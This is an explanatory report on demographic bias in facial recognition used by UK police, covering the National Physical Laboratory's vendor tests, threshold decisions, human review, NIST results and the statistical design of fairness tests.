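The ministry received the laboratory's initial findings in March 2024, according to the Home Office's *Police* (2026), a minister's written answer to Parliament. Police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024. Wilding and Boffey, in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, report from internal documents that the National Police Chiefs' Council then ordered a higher threshold, which greatly reduced the bias. The order was reversed about a month later, in October, because forces complained that they were getting fewer leads.

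The higher threshold had cut the share of searches that returned a potential match from 56% to 14%. The council's documents describe a serious loss of operational effectiveness and record the complaint that "a once effective tactic, returned results of limited benefit". The two percentages don't show how many of the missing matches were correct, so they don't show whether police lost many useful leads.

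Let *m* be the share of searches for people who are enrolled. The share of searches that return someone is then approximately

*m* × TPIR + (1 − *m*) × FPIR

Suppose that at the higher threshold the FPIR was close to zero and the TPIR was 92%, as in the laboratory's test at 0.90. Then *m* must be about 15% to give the observed 14%. At the lower threshold, 56 of every hundred searches returned someone, and at most 15 of those could have been mated. The rest, at least 41, would have returned only wrong people, and police would have lost very few real matches by using the higher threshold.

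Poor pictures strengthen the case for the lower threshold. If the TPIR at the higher threshold was only 50%, *m* would be 28%, and police would have lost up to half of the matches they could have found. Even then, half of the searches that returned someone at the lower threshold would have returned only wrong people. To choose between these accounts, the council would have needed to follow up a sample of the lost leads and count how many were correct.

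Neither the Home Office nor the council would tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold was in use. *Summary* (2025), the Home Office's response to the test, reports a TPIR of over 99% at the police setting. In the laboratory's data, a TPIR that high corresponds to a threshold of about 0.80 or lower, which suggests that the police setting is in that range. At those thresholds, the laboratory's FPIR was at least 2.7% against a far smaller database. *Summary* describes the bias as arising "in a limited set of circumstances".

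The Home Office announced in the same response, in December 2025, that it had bought a replacement algorithm that can run at settings with no significant demographic variation, and that it planned an operational test for early 2026. In the meantime, police reissued their training and guidance, and the Home Office asked the police inspectorate to examine how forces used the system. The data protection regulator, the ICO, had learned of the bias only the week before. Its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) calls it "disappointing" that neither the Home Office nor the police had told the regulator earlier, despite regular contact.

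The inspectorate, HMICFRS, published its findings in November 2026. It counted 291,341 retrospective searches in the year to March 2026, and 74% of them, about 216,000, gave officers at least one possible match to assess, according to *Facial recognition technology* (2026), an article by CaraComp, which sells face comparison software. The share rose from 56%, which could reflect a different threshold, better pictures, more enrolled people or a different way of counting.

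The inspectors also reported that the algorithm was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities, and that forces had kept custody images they should have deleted. Those images enlarge the database, so they add false matches for people who should no longer be in it. The inspectors called for a clearer statutory framework. The government had announced new legal safeguards and an independent watchdog a week earlier, in the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026).

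### Does human review limit the harm?

The police case for a low threshold depends on the human checks that follow a search. A trained operator compares the returned photographs with the picture from the crime. If the operator confirms a match, an investigating officer reviews it again and looks for other evidence, such as where the person was at the time. The Home Office's rules treat a match as intelligence and forbid decisions based on the software's results alone. A false candidate therefore takes up some of an operator's time, but nobody gets to review a true match that scores below the threshold.

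This kind of checking suits retrospective searches better than live ones because nobody is standing in front of an officer. Police have time to compare faces carefully and rule out someone who was in prison or abroad on the day. As of November 2025, forces had reported no wrongful arrests from searches of the national database, according to documents that Wilding and Boffey obtained.

Figures from Scotland are consistent with reviewers rejecting most candidates. The Scottish Biometrics Commissioner counted 81 positive matches or leads from 4,006 searches by Police Scotland, about 2%. These searches covered a child abuse image database as well as the national one. If they returned candidates anywhere near as often as the national figures suggest, nearly all of those candidates produced no match or lead. The figures don't show how often reviewers reject the right person or accept the wrong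 one.

Review can greatly reduce the harm without making it more equal. At the laboratory's rates for a threshold of 0.70, 716 of 1,000 non-mated searches for Black women would return someone, compared with 149 of 1,000 for White women. If reviewers correctly reject all the candidates in 95% of those searches in each group, false matches remain in about 36 and 7 searches respectively. The number of errors falls by a factor of 20, but the ratio between the groups is still about 5. To equalise the outcomes, reviewers would have to succeed in 99% of the searches for Black women while still succeeding in 95% of those for White women.

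The reviewers' task is also harder than comparing two random people. The software searches 19 million photographs and returns the faces most like the one in the picture, so the wrong candidates are the closest lookalikes in the database. The laboratory explicitly left human review out of its test, and the Home Office gives no figures for reviewers' accuracy, either overall or by group. The Home Office's confidence that existing procedures protect the public from the bias therefore rests on how those procedures are designed, without a measurement of how well they work.

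The inspectorate found that officers did not always follow them. Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), a summary of the Guardian's coverage, quotes the inspectorate's finding that some investigators "didn't know that RFR [retrospective facial recognition] results were intelligence rather than evidence". Some made too few enquiries before acting on a possible match. In a few cases, officers relied so heavily on the results that they took inappropriate action. Some users also submitted blurred pictures or pictures with several faces, which makes the software's candidates less reliable.

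Local Government Lawyer's *Police forces must make sure there is clear senior oversight* reports that audits by the data protection regulator also found mixed compliance across a sample of forces. POST links retrospective recognition to the wrongful arrest of an Asian man in January 2026.

The number of such failures is hard to establish. The Home Office had asked the inspectorate to find out whether the bias had affected people. That requires a record of who came under suspicion because of a search and whether the match was right. CaraComp reports that forces do not always log their searches, so a person could become a suspect with no record of why. Wilding and Boffey say that nobody knows how many people police have questioned after a false match. Even a complete count of wrongful arrests would miss those who were questioned but not arrested.

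## How should a test of demographic performance be built?

Before calculating any error rate, a tester has to decide how to sort people into groups, which images to leave out, how many people to include and where to set the threshold. Any of these choices can create, hide or reverse a difference between groups.

The main guide for biometric systems is the international standard ISO/IEC 19795-10, *Quantifying biometric system performance variation across demographic groups* (2024). It requires testers to write a plan before they start, naming the groups, the performance measures, the size of difference that matters and the target number of people. The standard leaves regulators and buyers to decide what difference is acceptable. ISO/IEC already lists the 2024 edition as due for revision.

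### Who decides which group a person belongs to?

The demographic labels in a test set can come from annotators who look at the photographs or from the people photographed. *FACET*, a test set from Meta (Gustafson, Rolland and colleagues, 2023), uses annotators' labels for 50,000 people in about 32,000 photographs. Trained annotators in six countries drew a box around each person and recorded the person's perceived age group, gender presentation and skin tone.

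Skin can look lighter or darker in a photograph depending on the lighting, and annotators' own skin tone can affect how they see other people's. Three annotators therefore rated each person on the ten-tone Monk scale, each choosing at least two neighbouring tones. The dataset records how many times annotators chose each tone. Gustafson and colleagues avoided the older Fitzpatrick scale because its six types describe how easily skin burns in the sun and distinguish poorly between darker tones. WIDER-FAIR relies on one annotator's judgement of ethnicity, so it can't be used to measure how often annotators disagree.

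*Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking* (Xiang, Andrews and colleagues, 2025) introduces FHIBE, a Sony AI dataset of 10,318 images of 1,981 people from 81 countries and territories. Participants reported their own pronouns, age, ancestry and skin tone, using the Fitzpatrick scale for skin tone.

Everyone in a FHIBE image signed a consent form that explained how Sony would use and share the pictures. Participants first had to pass a short English test to check that they could understand the terms. Recruiting companies could not reward referrals, since that might put pressure on someone to join. Participants can withdraw their images at any time and keep their payment, which for the median person was 12 times the local minimum wage. Sony tries to replace each withdrawn image with a similar one, so two tests run a year apart may use slightly different pictures. The researchers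 also used an image generator to paint over bystanders and number plates. They spent about $308,500 on collecting images and about $450,000 on checks, legal work and the data platform.

Self-reported labels can still be wrong. The recruiting companies paid more for people from hard-to-find groups, which gave some people a reason to submit pictures of someone else. Xiang and colleagues removed 3,848 suspicious images. They then searched by hand for pictures of 400 of the remaining people and found 14 of them online (3.5%).

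The source of a labelling error matters more than the number of errors. Suppose a detector misses 10% of group A and 20% of group B, the groups are the same size, and annotators assign a random tenth of each group to the other. The measured miss rates are 11% and 19%, so the gap shrinks, but group B's rate is still higher. If annotators instead tend to label people in dim photographs as dark-skinned, and the detector often misses people in dim photographs, the test will show a skin-tone gap even if none exists. For this reason, ISO/IEC advises against inferring a person's group from the same image that the system processes. FACET's annotators had only the images to judge from, but they also recorded the lighting on each person, which lets a tester compare people in similar light.

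Software is a poor substitute for either method. Geradts (2026), in *Demographic bias and likelihood-ratio calibration in forensic face comparison*, tried using a classifier to add ethnic labels to a well-known face dataset, but dropped the dataset from the study because the classifier was right only 54% of the time.

The choice of categories can also change the result. In the kiosk study by Cook and colleagues, measured skin lightness predicted misses better than self-reported race did. Broad categories can also hide differences between groups. When Geradts tested a commercial recognition system on real faces, its false match rate was 2.5 times the median group's for Indian faces, 2.1 times for Southeast Asian faces and 1.2 times for East Asian faces. A single "Asian" category would have given a figure of about 1.9.

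### Opposite results from FACET and FHIBE

On FACET, Gustafson and colleagues found that Faster R-CNN detected people with the lightest skin tone slightly more often than those with the darkest (98.4% against 96.5% at a minimum IoU of 0.5). Xiang and colleagues tested four person detectors, including Faster R-CNN, on FACET and FHIBE. The detectors again did better on people with lighter skin in FACET, but did better on people with darker skin in FHIBE.

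Differences between the photographs probably explain much of the disagreement between the two datasets, though the datasets also differ in their skin-tone scales and in who applied them. Xiang and colleagues found that detection also varied with body pose, whether people were hugging, the shape of the image and how much of the body was visible. FHIBE's subjects tend to stand near the centre of the picture and close to the camera. If people in one skin-tone group are more often lying down or partly hidden in a dataset, a detector will seem worse for that group.

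Detailed labels can help find such causes. Both face detectors in the FHIBE study, RetinaFace and MTCNN, did better on people who use "she" than on people who use "he". For RetinaFace, a lack of visible hair explained a significant part of the gap. Men without visible hair were often bald, while women without it usually wore close-fitting headwear that left a clear outline of the face. The score again averages recall over several minimum IoUs, so some of the gap may come from badly placed boxes on bald men rather than missed faces.

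### Which images does the test leave out?

A recognition test usually skips any image in which the software finds no face. To measure how many images this can exclude, Geradts, of the Netherlands Forensic Institute, generated 4,991 artificial people from 18 ancestry groups and made 215,341 images of them, including passport photographs, everyday scenes, imitation CCTV stills and simulated video.

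The face detector SCRFD found no face in 14.9% of the images. Running a second detector, YuNet, on those images cut the failures to 3.4% and recovered about 25,000 images. The commercial system had its own face finder, which ignored faces whose eyes were closer together in the picture than a set minimum. It failed on 22% of the images with the default minimum and on 3.3% with a lower one. Most of the lost images were CCTV stills and video frames with small faces.

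The groups also differed most on those images. All eight recognition systems showed negligible differences on passport photographs. On CCTV stills and video, South Asian, Southeast Asian and Afro-Caribbean faces were falsely matched two to three times as often as average, and European faces almost never. A tester who kept the default setting would therefore have discarded much of the evidence of a difference without seeing any error message.

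The table shows the commercial system's results with the lower minimum. Geradts set the threshold separately for each kind of image so that one in a thousand comparisons between different people gave a false match.

| Images | Missed matches | Group with the most false matches | Its false match rate, relative to the average | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday scenes | 13.2% | Afro-Caribbean | 3.7 | 1.2–6.8 |
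| CCTV stills | 17.1% | Afro-Caribbean | 3.4 | 1.6–5.9 |
| Video | 44.0% | Indonesian | 2.5 | 1.4–3.7 |

The direction of these differences is better established than their size. The image generator made some groups' faces too similar, so Geradts discarded 70% of the West African candidates as near-duplicates, compared with 26% of the Northern European ones. With a second generator, one of his main measures of disparity was roughly half as large. In two collections of real faces, BFW and RFW, Indian faces again had more false matches than average and White faces far fewer.

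Geradts recommends that testers publish their face detector settings and the failure rate for each group, and that they count a failure to detect an enrolled person's face as a missed match.

Quality filters can also exclude groups unevenly. Kabbani, Raja and colleagues (2025), in *Demographic Variability in Face Image Quality Measures*, tested the image quality measures in another international standard. Most, including the overall quality score, showed no clear difference between groups. But two measures, average brightness and the range between dark and light, gave lower scores to darker skin. A tester who discarded images that scored badly on either would remove more images of dark-skinned people. The study left out images in which its software found no face, so its results don't cover the hardest images.

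Excluding images can change who is in the test, even when the exclusion is justified. The images that Xiang and colleagues removed from FHIBE as suspicious more often showed older people and people with lighter skin, so the final dataset has fewer of both.

### When the images cause the gap

In *FairDeFace*, Moosavi Khorzooghi, Thota and colleagues (2025) studied software that disguises faces to protect privacy. They needed a reliable face detector, so they tested five on ordinary photographs from four datasets. MTCNN found nearly every face in all four datasets. RetinaFace and SSD did so in three, but in the fourth, BFW, RetinaFace found 28% of the faces and SSD found almost none.

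BFW has eight subgroups, one for each combination of sex and four ethnic categories. RetinaFace's detection rate differed by at least 2% in 27 of the 28 pairs of subgroups. On the other three datasets, no two groups differed by that much. A tester who used only BFW would have concluded that RetinaFace's detection rate differs between almost any two groups.

Moosavi Khorzooghi and colleagues blame the quality of BFW's images. MTCNN's success shows the faces are detectable, and RetinaFace's results elsewhere show it can find faces from the same broad groups. Geradts describes the BFW pictures as small crops. A detector trained on whole scenes may miss a face that fills a small picture to its edges, and the way software resizes the picture could make this worse.

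Like a difference in lighting, a difference in picture size can produce a demographic gap even if the detector works equally well for every group at any given size. The detector will find fewer faces from whichever group has more small crops. A tester can check for this by comparing pictures of the same size, adding a margin around each face, or running a second detector. A very low detection rate for everyone is a reason to run these checks before comparing groups.

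### How many people does each group need?

Suppose a system's true error rate is 1% for group A and 2% for group B. By convention, a tester accepts a 5% risk of reporting a difference when there is none (a type I error) and a 20% risk of missing a real one (a type II error). With one image per person, the number of people needed in each group is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

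where p₁ and p₂ are the two error rates, 1.96 corresponds to the 5% risk and 0.84 to the 20% risk. For 1% and 2%, this is 7.84 × 0.0295 / 0.0001, or about 2,300 people per group. FHIBE has fewer people than that in total. Telling 10% from 20% takes only about 200 per group, although the ratio is the same, because errors are more common.

Extra photographs of the same people help much less than extra people. If a detector misses someone because he is bald, it will probably miss him in other pictures too. The number of independent images that a test is worth is roughly

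total images / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where m is the number of images per person and ρ is the correlation between the results for two images of the same person. BFW has 2,500 images in each subgroup, which looks like enough to tell 1% from 2%. But they show only 100 people, with 25 images each. If ρ is 0.5, they are worth 2,500 / 13, or about 190 independent images. Even an unlimited number of pictures of those 100 people would be worth only 200.

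Geradts made 1.9 million comparisons between different people in BFW, but these involved only 800 people. One man with a common type of face can cause false matches in hundreds of these comparisons, so the errors are not independent. Fogliato, Patil and Perona (2023), in *Confidence Intervals for Error Rates in 1:1 Matching Tasks*, point out that researchers have often overlooked this dependence, and that it makes uncertainty hard to assess when errors are rare.

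One solution is to resample people instead of images. The tester draws people at random, allowing repeats, keeps all of each person's images together, and recalculates the error rates. After many rounds, the spread of the results shows how much they depend on who happened to be in the test. Geradts did this 1,000 times with nearly 5,000 artificial people, and his interval for Afro-Caribbean faces on CCTV stills still ran from 1.6 to 5.9 times the average.

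### Why "not significant" does not mean "no difference"

A test with too few people will usually miss a real difference. With 500 people per group, a tester would detect a difference between error rates of 1% and 2% only about a quarter of the time. If the system made 5 errors on group A and 10 on group B, the measured gap would be 1 percentage point, with a 95% confidence interval from about −0.5 to 2.5 points. That result is not statistically significant, and it is compatible both with no gap and with a gap of more than 2 points.

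When Xiang and colleagues looked only at images in which most of the body was visible, Faster R-CNN no longer showed a significant difference between skin tones. They conclude that partly hidden bodies cause most of the disparity. That may be right, but the subset has fewer people than the full dataset, and the difference may have lost significance for that reason alone. Comparing the size of the gap in the subset and in the full dataset, with the uncertainty of each, would distinguish the two explanations.

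To show that a system works about equally well for two groups, a tester should choose the largest acceptable gap in error rates in advance and check that the whole confidence interval for the difference lies within that limit. With 500 people per group and an error rate of exactly 1% in both, the interval extends about 1.2 points either side of zero, so a gap of 1 point can't be ruled out. With 2,300 people per group, it extends about 0.6 points either side, which is narrow enough to rule out a 1-point gap.

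Testing more groups raises the risk of a false alarm, because each comparison adds another chance of one. If the groups in BFW did not differ at all, testing all 28 pairs at the usual 5% level would produce an average of 1.4 false alarms, and about an even chance of at least one. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of comparisons, which gives about 0.18% here. This stricter level requires a larger test, with about 4,600 people per group instead of 2,300 to tell 1% from 2%.

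FHIBE's labels for age, pronouns, ancestry and skin tone combine into 1,234 groups, with a median of nine images each. Comparing every pair would take about 760,000 tests and produce about 38,000 false positives at the 5% level. Xiang and colleagues therefore left out groups with fewer than ten people and applied the Bonferroni correction. Among the remaining groups, RetinaFace did best on women of Asian ancestry with the lightest skin type and worst on men of African ancestry with the second lightest skin type. MTCNN did best on women of African ancestry with the second lightest skin type and worst on men of European ancestry with the fourth lightest.

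The correction limits false alarms but does not make the estimated gaps more precise. A group of ten can rank last because the model does poorly on two or three of its members, and picking the best and worst of many groups tends to exaggerate the gap between them. Xiang and colleagues also report larger disparities for combinations of skin tone and ancestry than for either alone, but some of that increase could come from comparing more, smaller groups.

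### One threshold for everyone

An operator normally sets one threshold for everybody, so a test should compare groups at a shared threshold. For face verification, Xiang and colleagues instead set a separate threshold for each group, at the point where one in a thousand comparisons between different people was a false match. They compared how many correct matches the system accepted in each group. This shows how well a system can tell the members of each group apart, but it makes every group's false match rate the same.

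Geradts used one threshold for all groups, set to an overall false match rate of 1 per thousand. Averaged over six recognition systems, the rate on the BFW dataset was 1.7 per thousand for Indian faces, 1.4 for Asian, 0.7 for Black and 0.17 for White faces. Setting a separate threshold for each group would have made all four rates 1 per thousand and hidden this tenfold difference.

Forensic laboratories face a similar problem when they report a likelihood ratio instead of a match. A likelihood ratio of 1,000 means that the similarity score is 1,000 times as probable if the two pictures show the same person as if they show different people. Laboratories use example comparisons to work out how to convert scores into these ratios. Geradts found that a single conversion for all groups overstated the evidence about twofold for Indonesian faces and understated it about 2.6-fold for Northern European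 ones, relative to the average group. The usual overall measure of accuracy did not reveal this. Separate conversions for each group did not improve that measure, and they would require a laboratory to establish a suspect's ancestry first. Geradts recommends reporting the error for each group and type of image.

Testers should report results at several thresholds, each applied to all groups, because the worst-affected group can change with the threshold. In the National Physical Laboratory's test, for example, Black women had the most false positives at a threshold of 0.80, while Black men had the most missed matches at 0.90.

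The formula for the gap matters too. ISO/IEC allows testers to subtract one group's error rate from another's or to divide them. Applied to FACET's results for Faster R-CNN, the two methods disagree about which setting has the larger disparity:

| Minimum IoU | Missed, lightest skin tone | Missed, darkest skin tone | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.6% | 3.5% | 1.9 points | 2.2 |
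| 0.75 | 15.0% | 19.6% | 4.6 points | 1.3 |

The difference in miss rates shows how many more people per hundred the detector misses in one group than in another, and the ratio shows how many times as likely a miss is. The ratio becomes unstable when the group in the denominator has almost no misses, and can't be calculated when it has none.

Comparing two groups by the ratio of their success rates can hide a large gap in their error rates. *FairDeFace* counts two groups as unequal if one group's success rate falls short of the other's by more than a chosen tolerance, often 20%. A detector that finds 99% of one group's faces and 80% of another's would pass at that tolerance, because 80 / 99 is 0.81, even though it misses faces in the second group 20 times as often. Moosavi Khorzooghi and colleagues therefore report results at five tolerances, from 20% down to 2%. On one dataset, OpenCV's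 face detector passed the comparison between men and women at four of them and failed at the strictest. If testers publish each group's error rate and the number of people it is based on, readers can apply whichever formula and tolerance suit their use.

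## Do demographic results for one system hold for others?

The National Physical Laboratory has tested four face recognition products on the same group of about 400 people, so differences between the products can't come from different test subjects. The demographic group that the software missed most often varied by product, but White people had the fewest false matches with all four. The size of the gap between White people and other groups varied greatly.

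### Four products, one group of people

In its Cognitec test, the National Physical Laboratory searched for still photographs in a database of about 180,000 custody images. The laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025) repeats that test with the algorithm that the Home Office's new matching service will use. Mansfield's *Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement Equitability Study* (2023) tests NEC's NeoFace V4 on stills and video. The laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) uses only the video.

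The video comes from five police deployments of live facial recognition in London and Cardiff in summer 2022. Each subject walked past the cameras about ten times among the ordinary crowd, and staff scanned a badge to log each pass. The laboratory later replayed the video against its own watchlist.

In searches of still photographs with no threshold, the NEC and Idemia systems ranked the right person first every time, and Cognitec's did so in all but three searches. The photographs are too easy for rankings to reveal demographic gaps, so gaps appear only when a threshold applies.

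Even then, Idemia made no errors for any group at thresholds between 3,051, its highest score for a wrong match, and 3,981, its lowest for a correct one. NEC's scores overlapped slightly. Thirteen correct matches scored below 0.653, its highest score for a wrong match, typically because of reflections in glasses or shadows over the eyes.

The laboratory considers Idemia equitable within the error-free range. That is reasonable for these pictures, but the laboratory found the range using the same searches it used to judge equity, and only 60 of the subjects were Black women. With no errors among those 60, up to about 5% of Black women could still be prone to errors.

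A larger database would also shrink the range. Idemia's false positive identification rate (FPIR) fell from 10% to 1% as the threshold rose from 1,860 to 2,343. If it kept falling at that exponential rate, it would be about 0.004% at a threshold of 3,500. With a database a hundred times larger, roughly the size of the Police National Database, it would be about 0.4%, and demographic gaps could reappear.

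### Which people does the software miss?

The table shows the true positive identification rate (TPIR) at a strict threshold for each product.

| Group | Cognitec, stills, 0.90 | Idemia, stills, 7,727 | NEC, video, 0.60 | Corsight, video, 55 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian women | 96.9% | 96.7% | 91% | 89.2% |
| Asian men | 99.0% | 98.3% | 90% | 92.4% |
| Black women | 90.1% | 90.2% | 83% | 87.8% |
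| Black men | 83.0% | 95.3% | 90% | 94.3% |
| White women | 92.1% | 94.3% | 89% | 88.8% |
| White men | 90.5% | 96.0% | 88% | 86.5% |
| Everyone | 91.9% | 95.0% | 89% | 89.3% |

Cognitec's rate was lowest for Black men, while Corsight's was highest for Black men and lowest for White men. Idemia's and NEC's rates were lowest for Black women.

Only some of these differences are statistically significant. The p-value is the probability of a gap at least this large if the groups did not really differ, and the laboratory counts a result as significant if p is below 0.05:

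- **Cognitec:** The gap between Black men and Black women just missed significance (p = 0.051). The differences between ethnic groups were significant, with Asian people found most often and Black people least often.
- **Idemia:** The gap between Black women and Black men was significant (p = 0.04). So were the higher rates for men than for women and for Asian people than for the other two groups.
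- **NEC:** The gap between Black women and everyone else was not significant (p = 0.051).
- **Corsight:** No difference by sex, ethnicity or age was significant at this threshold. Comparing all six groups gave p = 0.15.

The reversal between Cognitec and Idemia is better supported than either gap alone. Cognitec found Black women 7.1 points more often than Black men, and Idemia found them 5.1 points less often, so the two gaps differ by 12.2 points. Combining the laboratory's standard errors gives a 95% margin of about 8.4 points on that difference, so the interval excludes zero. The true margin is probably smaller, because this calculation treats the tests as independent, but both used the same people, and some of them are likely to be difficult for any product.

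The reversal doesn't come from the choice of threshold. At a threshold of 8,640, where Idemia's overall TPIR was 90.0%, it found 82.0% of Black women and 88.8% of Black men, an even wider gap in the same direction.

Three of the four products, all except Cognitec, found Black women less often than Black men. For Corsight, the laboratory reports only a comparison of all six groups. The standard errors suggest that Corsight's 6.5-point gap between Black women and Black men would be about as statistically significant as Idemia's if tested alone, but choosing one pair after seeing the results makes a chance finding more likely.

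When men and women are combined, three of the four products found Asian people most often, then White people, then Black people. The fourth, Corsight, found about 91% of both Black and Asian people and 88% of White people. At a more lenient threshold of 40, Corsight found 97.4% of Black people, 95.6% of Asian people and 94.2% of White people, and this difference was significant (p = 0.043).

Some of Corsight's result may come from the day of filming. More Black subjects attended on 28 July than on any other day, and that was Corsight's best day:

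| Day and place | NEC | Corsight |
|---|---|---|
| 7 July, Oxford Street | 90% | 84.2% |
| 14 July, Oxford Street | 91% | 91.0% |
| 16 July, Oxford Street | 83% | 85.4% |
| 28 July, Piccadilly Circus | 89% | 93.3% |
| 13 August, Cardiff | 94% | 91.2% |

The laboratory says this uneven attendance contributed to the demographic differences. But NEC's performance on 28 July was average, so attending then gave Black subjects no advantage. The same imbalance in the test data can therefore produce a gap for one product but not another. Comparing groups filmed on the same day would show how much of Corsight's gap remains.

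### Which people does the software falsely match?

The next table uses thresholds at which three of the products had a similar overall FPIR.

| Group | Cognitec, 0.80 | Idemia, 2,212 | Corsight, 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asian women | 3.0% | 2.1% | 4.3% |
| Asian men | 5.3% | 2.8% | 2.0% |
| Black women | 9.9% | 3.8% | 10.2% |
| Black men | 0.4% | 0.8% | 3.1% |
| White women | 0.1% | 1.1% | 0.2% |
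| White men | 0.0% | 1.9% | 0.4% |
| Everyone | 2.7% | 2.0% | 2.9% |

Black women had the highest false positive identification rate (FPIR) with all three products. Their rate was about 5 times the lowest group's with Idemia and about 40 times with Corsight. With Cognitec, the lowest group's rate was zero, so no ratio can be calculated. The differences between ethnic groups were significant for Cognitec and Corsight but not for Idemia, even at a lower threshold where Idemia's overall FPIR was 5%.

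The result for Black women does not extend to Black men, who had the lowest rate of all with Idemia and the third highest with Corsight. Reporting a single figure for Black people would hide this difference.

Mansfield counted how many people NEC's software falsely matched at a threshold of 0.56. In the video, it falsely matched 22 Black, 8 Asian and 3 White subjects, although Black subjects made only 29% of the passes. This imbalance was significant. In the searches with stills, it falsely matched 11 Black, 4 Asian and 2 White subjects. Black people were about two-thirds of those falsely matched in both tests, so the pattern does not depend on whether the software receives stills or video. Mansfield suggests that police could use stills to check a watchlist for unequal false positive rates before a live deployment.

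The results for sex were less consistent across systems. Women had significantly more false matches than men with Cognitec and Corsight. The difference was not significant with Idemia, and the software in the NEC video test falsely matched 16 women and 17 men.

Corsight's demographic differences in FPIR were significant at a threshold of 50 but not at 55, because the lower threshold produced more false alerts, which made the imbalance easier to detect. At 55, there were only seven false alerts, from three people. The laboratory averages each person's own rate, so its figure of 0.83% for 60 Black women implies that one woman triggered an alert on about half of her passes, accounting for five of the seven alerts. At 50, there were 21 false alerts, about 16 of them for Black women.

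The size of the watchlist also affects whether the laboratory considers Corsight equitable. Police guidance suggests an FPIR below 1 in 1,000. At a threshold of 50, the expected FPIR for Black women is about 1 in 375 with 18,000 images on the watchlist and 1 in 3,750 with 1,800, so the laboratory considers the algorithm equitable only with the shorter list.

All four tests used the same subjects, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement across four separate sets of subjects. A few people whose faces resemble many others could raise the same demographic group's rate in every test. For example, one person in the NEC test resembled five different people in the database closely enough to score above 0.6, and Mansfield could not find out why.

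### NIST's tests of many algorithms

The US standards institute NIST measured demographic differences in 189 algorithms from 99 developers in its *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2019), according to Biometric Update's *NIST report tackles issue of bias in facial biometrics*. The data came from US government databases and included 18.27 million images of 8.49 million people, according to NIST's announcement of the results. Race was recorded only for police mugshots. For the other images, NIST used country of birth as a rough substitute and limited the analysis to 24 countries with little long-distance immigration.

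Those algorithms are now at least seven years old, but NIST still runs similar tests. *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard*, a set of NIST slides updated in December 2025, describes its current test of database searches. The test covers men and women born in Eastern Europe, West Africa, East Asia and South Asia. The database holds about 728,000 border-crossing photographs of 350,000 people, and the searches use about 858,000 good-quality photographs like those in visa applications.

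NIST sets each algorithm's threshold so that 0.2% of searches for Eastern European women who are not in the database return someone (an FPIR of 0.2%). With one algorithm, the FPIR for East Asian women was about 40%, or 200 times as high. With another, no group's FPIR was above 0.6%, three times the rate for Eastern European women.

Part of the 200-fold difference arises because the database contains more East Asian women (94,115) than Eastern European women (27,994). If false matches occur only within a group, the difference per comparison is about 60-fold. The same adjustment increases the difference for West African women. In an example from the slides, their FPIR was about 19 times that of Eastern European women, but the database contains only 10,675 West African women, so the difference per comparison is about 50-fold.

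Although the size of the gaps varies so much, NIST reports that most leading algorithms produce more false positives for Asian and African faces, for women, and for the old and very young. Their false positive rates also differ between groups much more than their rates of missed matches do. NIST notes that there are exceptions and that some algorithms are not very sensitive to demographics. Singal (2026), in *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities*, reports that the gaps remained in NIST's September 2026 results for one-to-one comparison.

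NIST's patterns for ethnicity and sex broadly match the laboratory's results, though NIST tested different people. The recurring false matches for Black women are therefore unlikely to be due only to which 60 Black women took part in the British tests. Every system in Geradts's forensic study also erred in the same direction on CCTV-style images.

The age pattern in the British tests does not match NIST's. In all four British tests, people in their twenties had the most false matches and those over about 42 had the fewest. As in the Cognitec test, this is probably because the laboratory's database had fewer people of the older subjects' age to confuse them with. NIST's one-to-one tests remove this effect by comparing each face with others of the same age group, sex and region. NIST also groups people over 65 separately, whereas the laboratory's oldest group starts at 42.

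For one algorithm in NIST's slides, about 1 in 72 comparisons between different Nigerian women over 65 gave a false match, compared with 1 in 16,000 between Polish men aged 20 to 35. A product that rarely gave false matches for older women in the laboratory's test might give them much more often if police enrolled many older women.

### What would make a pattern general?

Systems that make errors for the same reason will probably show the same demographic gap. NIST's summary page, *FRTE Demographics*, separates the causes of false positives from those of missed matches.

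False positives occur even with excellent photographs. They become more common for a group when an algorithm gives higher similarity scores to pairs of different people in that group, which can happen when the training data contain too few of its members. If many developers train on collections that lack the same groups, their products will tend to produce more false positives for those groups. The experiments that left ethnic groups out of training support this explanation, because errors on African faces nearly tripled when the training data contained none.

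A small shift in similarity scores can greatly change the false match rate. Suppose that scores for pairs of different people are normally distributed with the same standard deviation in groups A and B, and that the threshold is four standard deviations above group A's average. About 3 in 100,000 comparisons in group A then give a false match. If group B's average is half a standard deviation higher, its false match rate is about 7 times as high as group A's, and if it is a full standard deviation higher, about 43 times. The ratio between groups can therefore differ greatly between two products even when the disparity has the same cause in both.

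Missed matches depend more on image quality. A camera may underexpose dark skin or overexpose fair skin, and a camera fixed at one height will photograph very tall or short people at an angle. All products that use the camera receive the same poor pictures, so they may all miss the same people. A better camera could reduce the gap for all of these products.

However, photography can't be the whole explanation. Cognitec and Idemia received the same photographs of Black men, but at their strict thresholds Cognitec found 83.0% of them and Idemia found 95.3%. NIST also says that poor photographs may increase or reduce false positive gaps, depending on the algorithm.

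Other causes are specific to a product. Developers choose whether to train an algorithm to equalise false positive rates across demographic groups, and NIST says some have reduced their gaps since 2019. When searching a database, many products compare the new face with each enrolled face in turn, but others adjust the scores according to who else is enrolled, or use an index to skip most comparisons. A product's one-to-one comparison results may therefore be a poor guide to its performance in searches.

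Demographic bias also varies between systems in a related task, detecting computer-generated faces. A 2025 study of five such detectors found that their biases did not correlate strongly with one another. Knowing which groups one detector misjudges would therefore be little help in predicting another's mistakes.

### Results belong to a version and its settings

The Police National Database uses version 5.5 of Cognitec's software, but the current version is 5.9, according to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*. A Cognitec marketing manager told the publication that upgrades since 5.5 had improved accuracy and greatly reduced bias. The laboratory tested only 5.5, so its results are good evidence about the software police were using, but they don't establish how version 5.9 performs for any demographic group.

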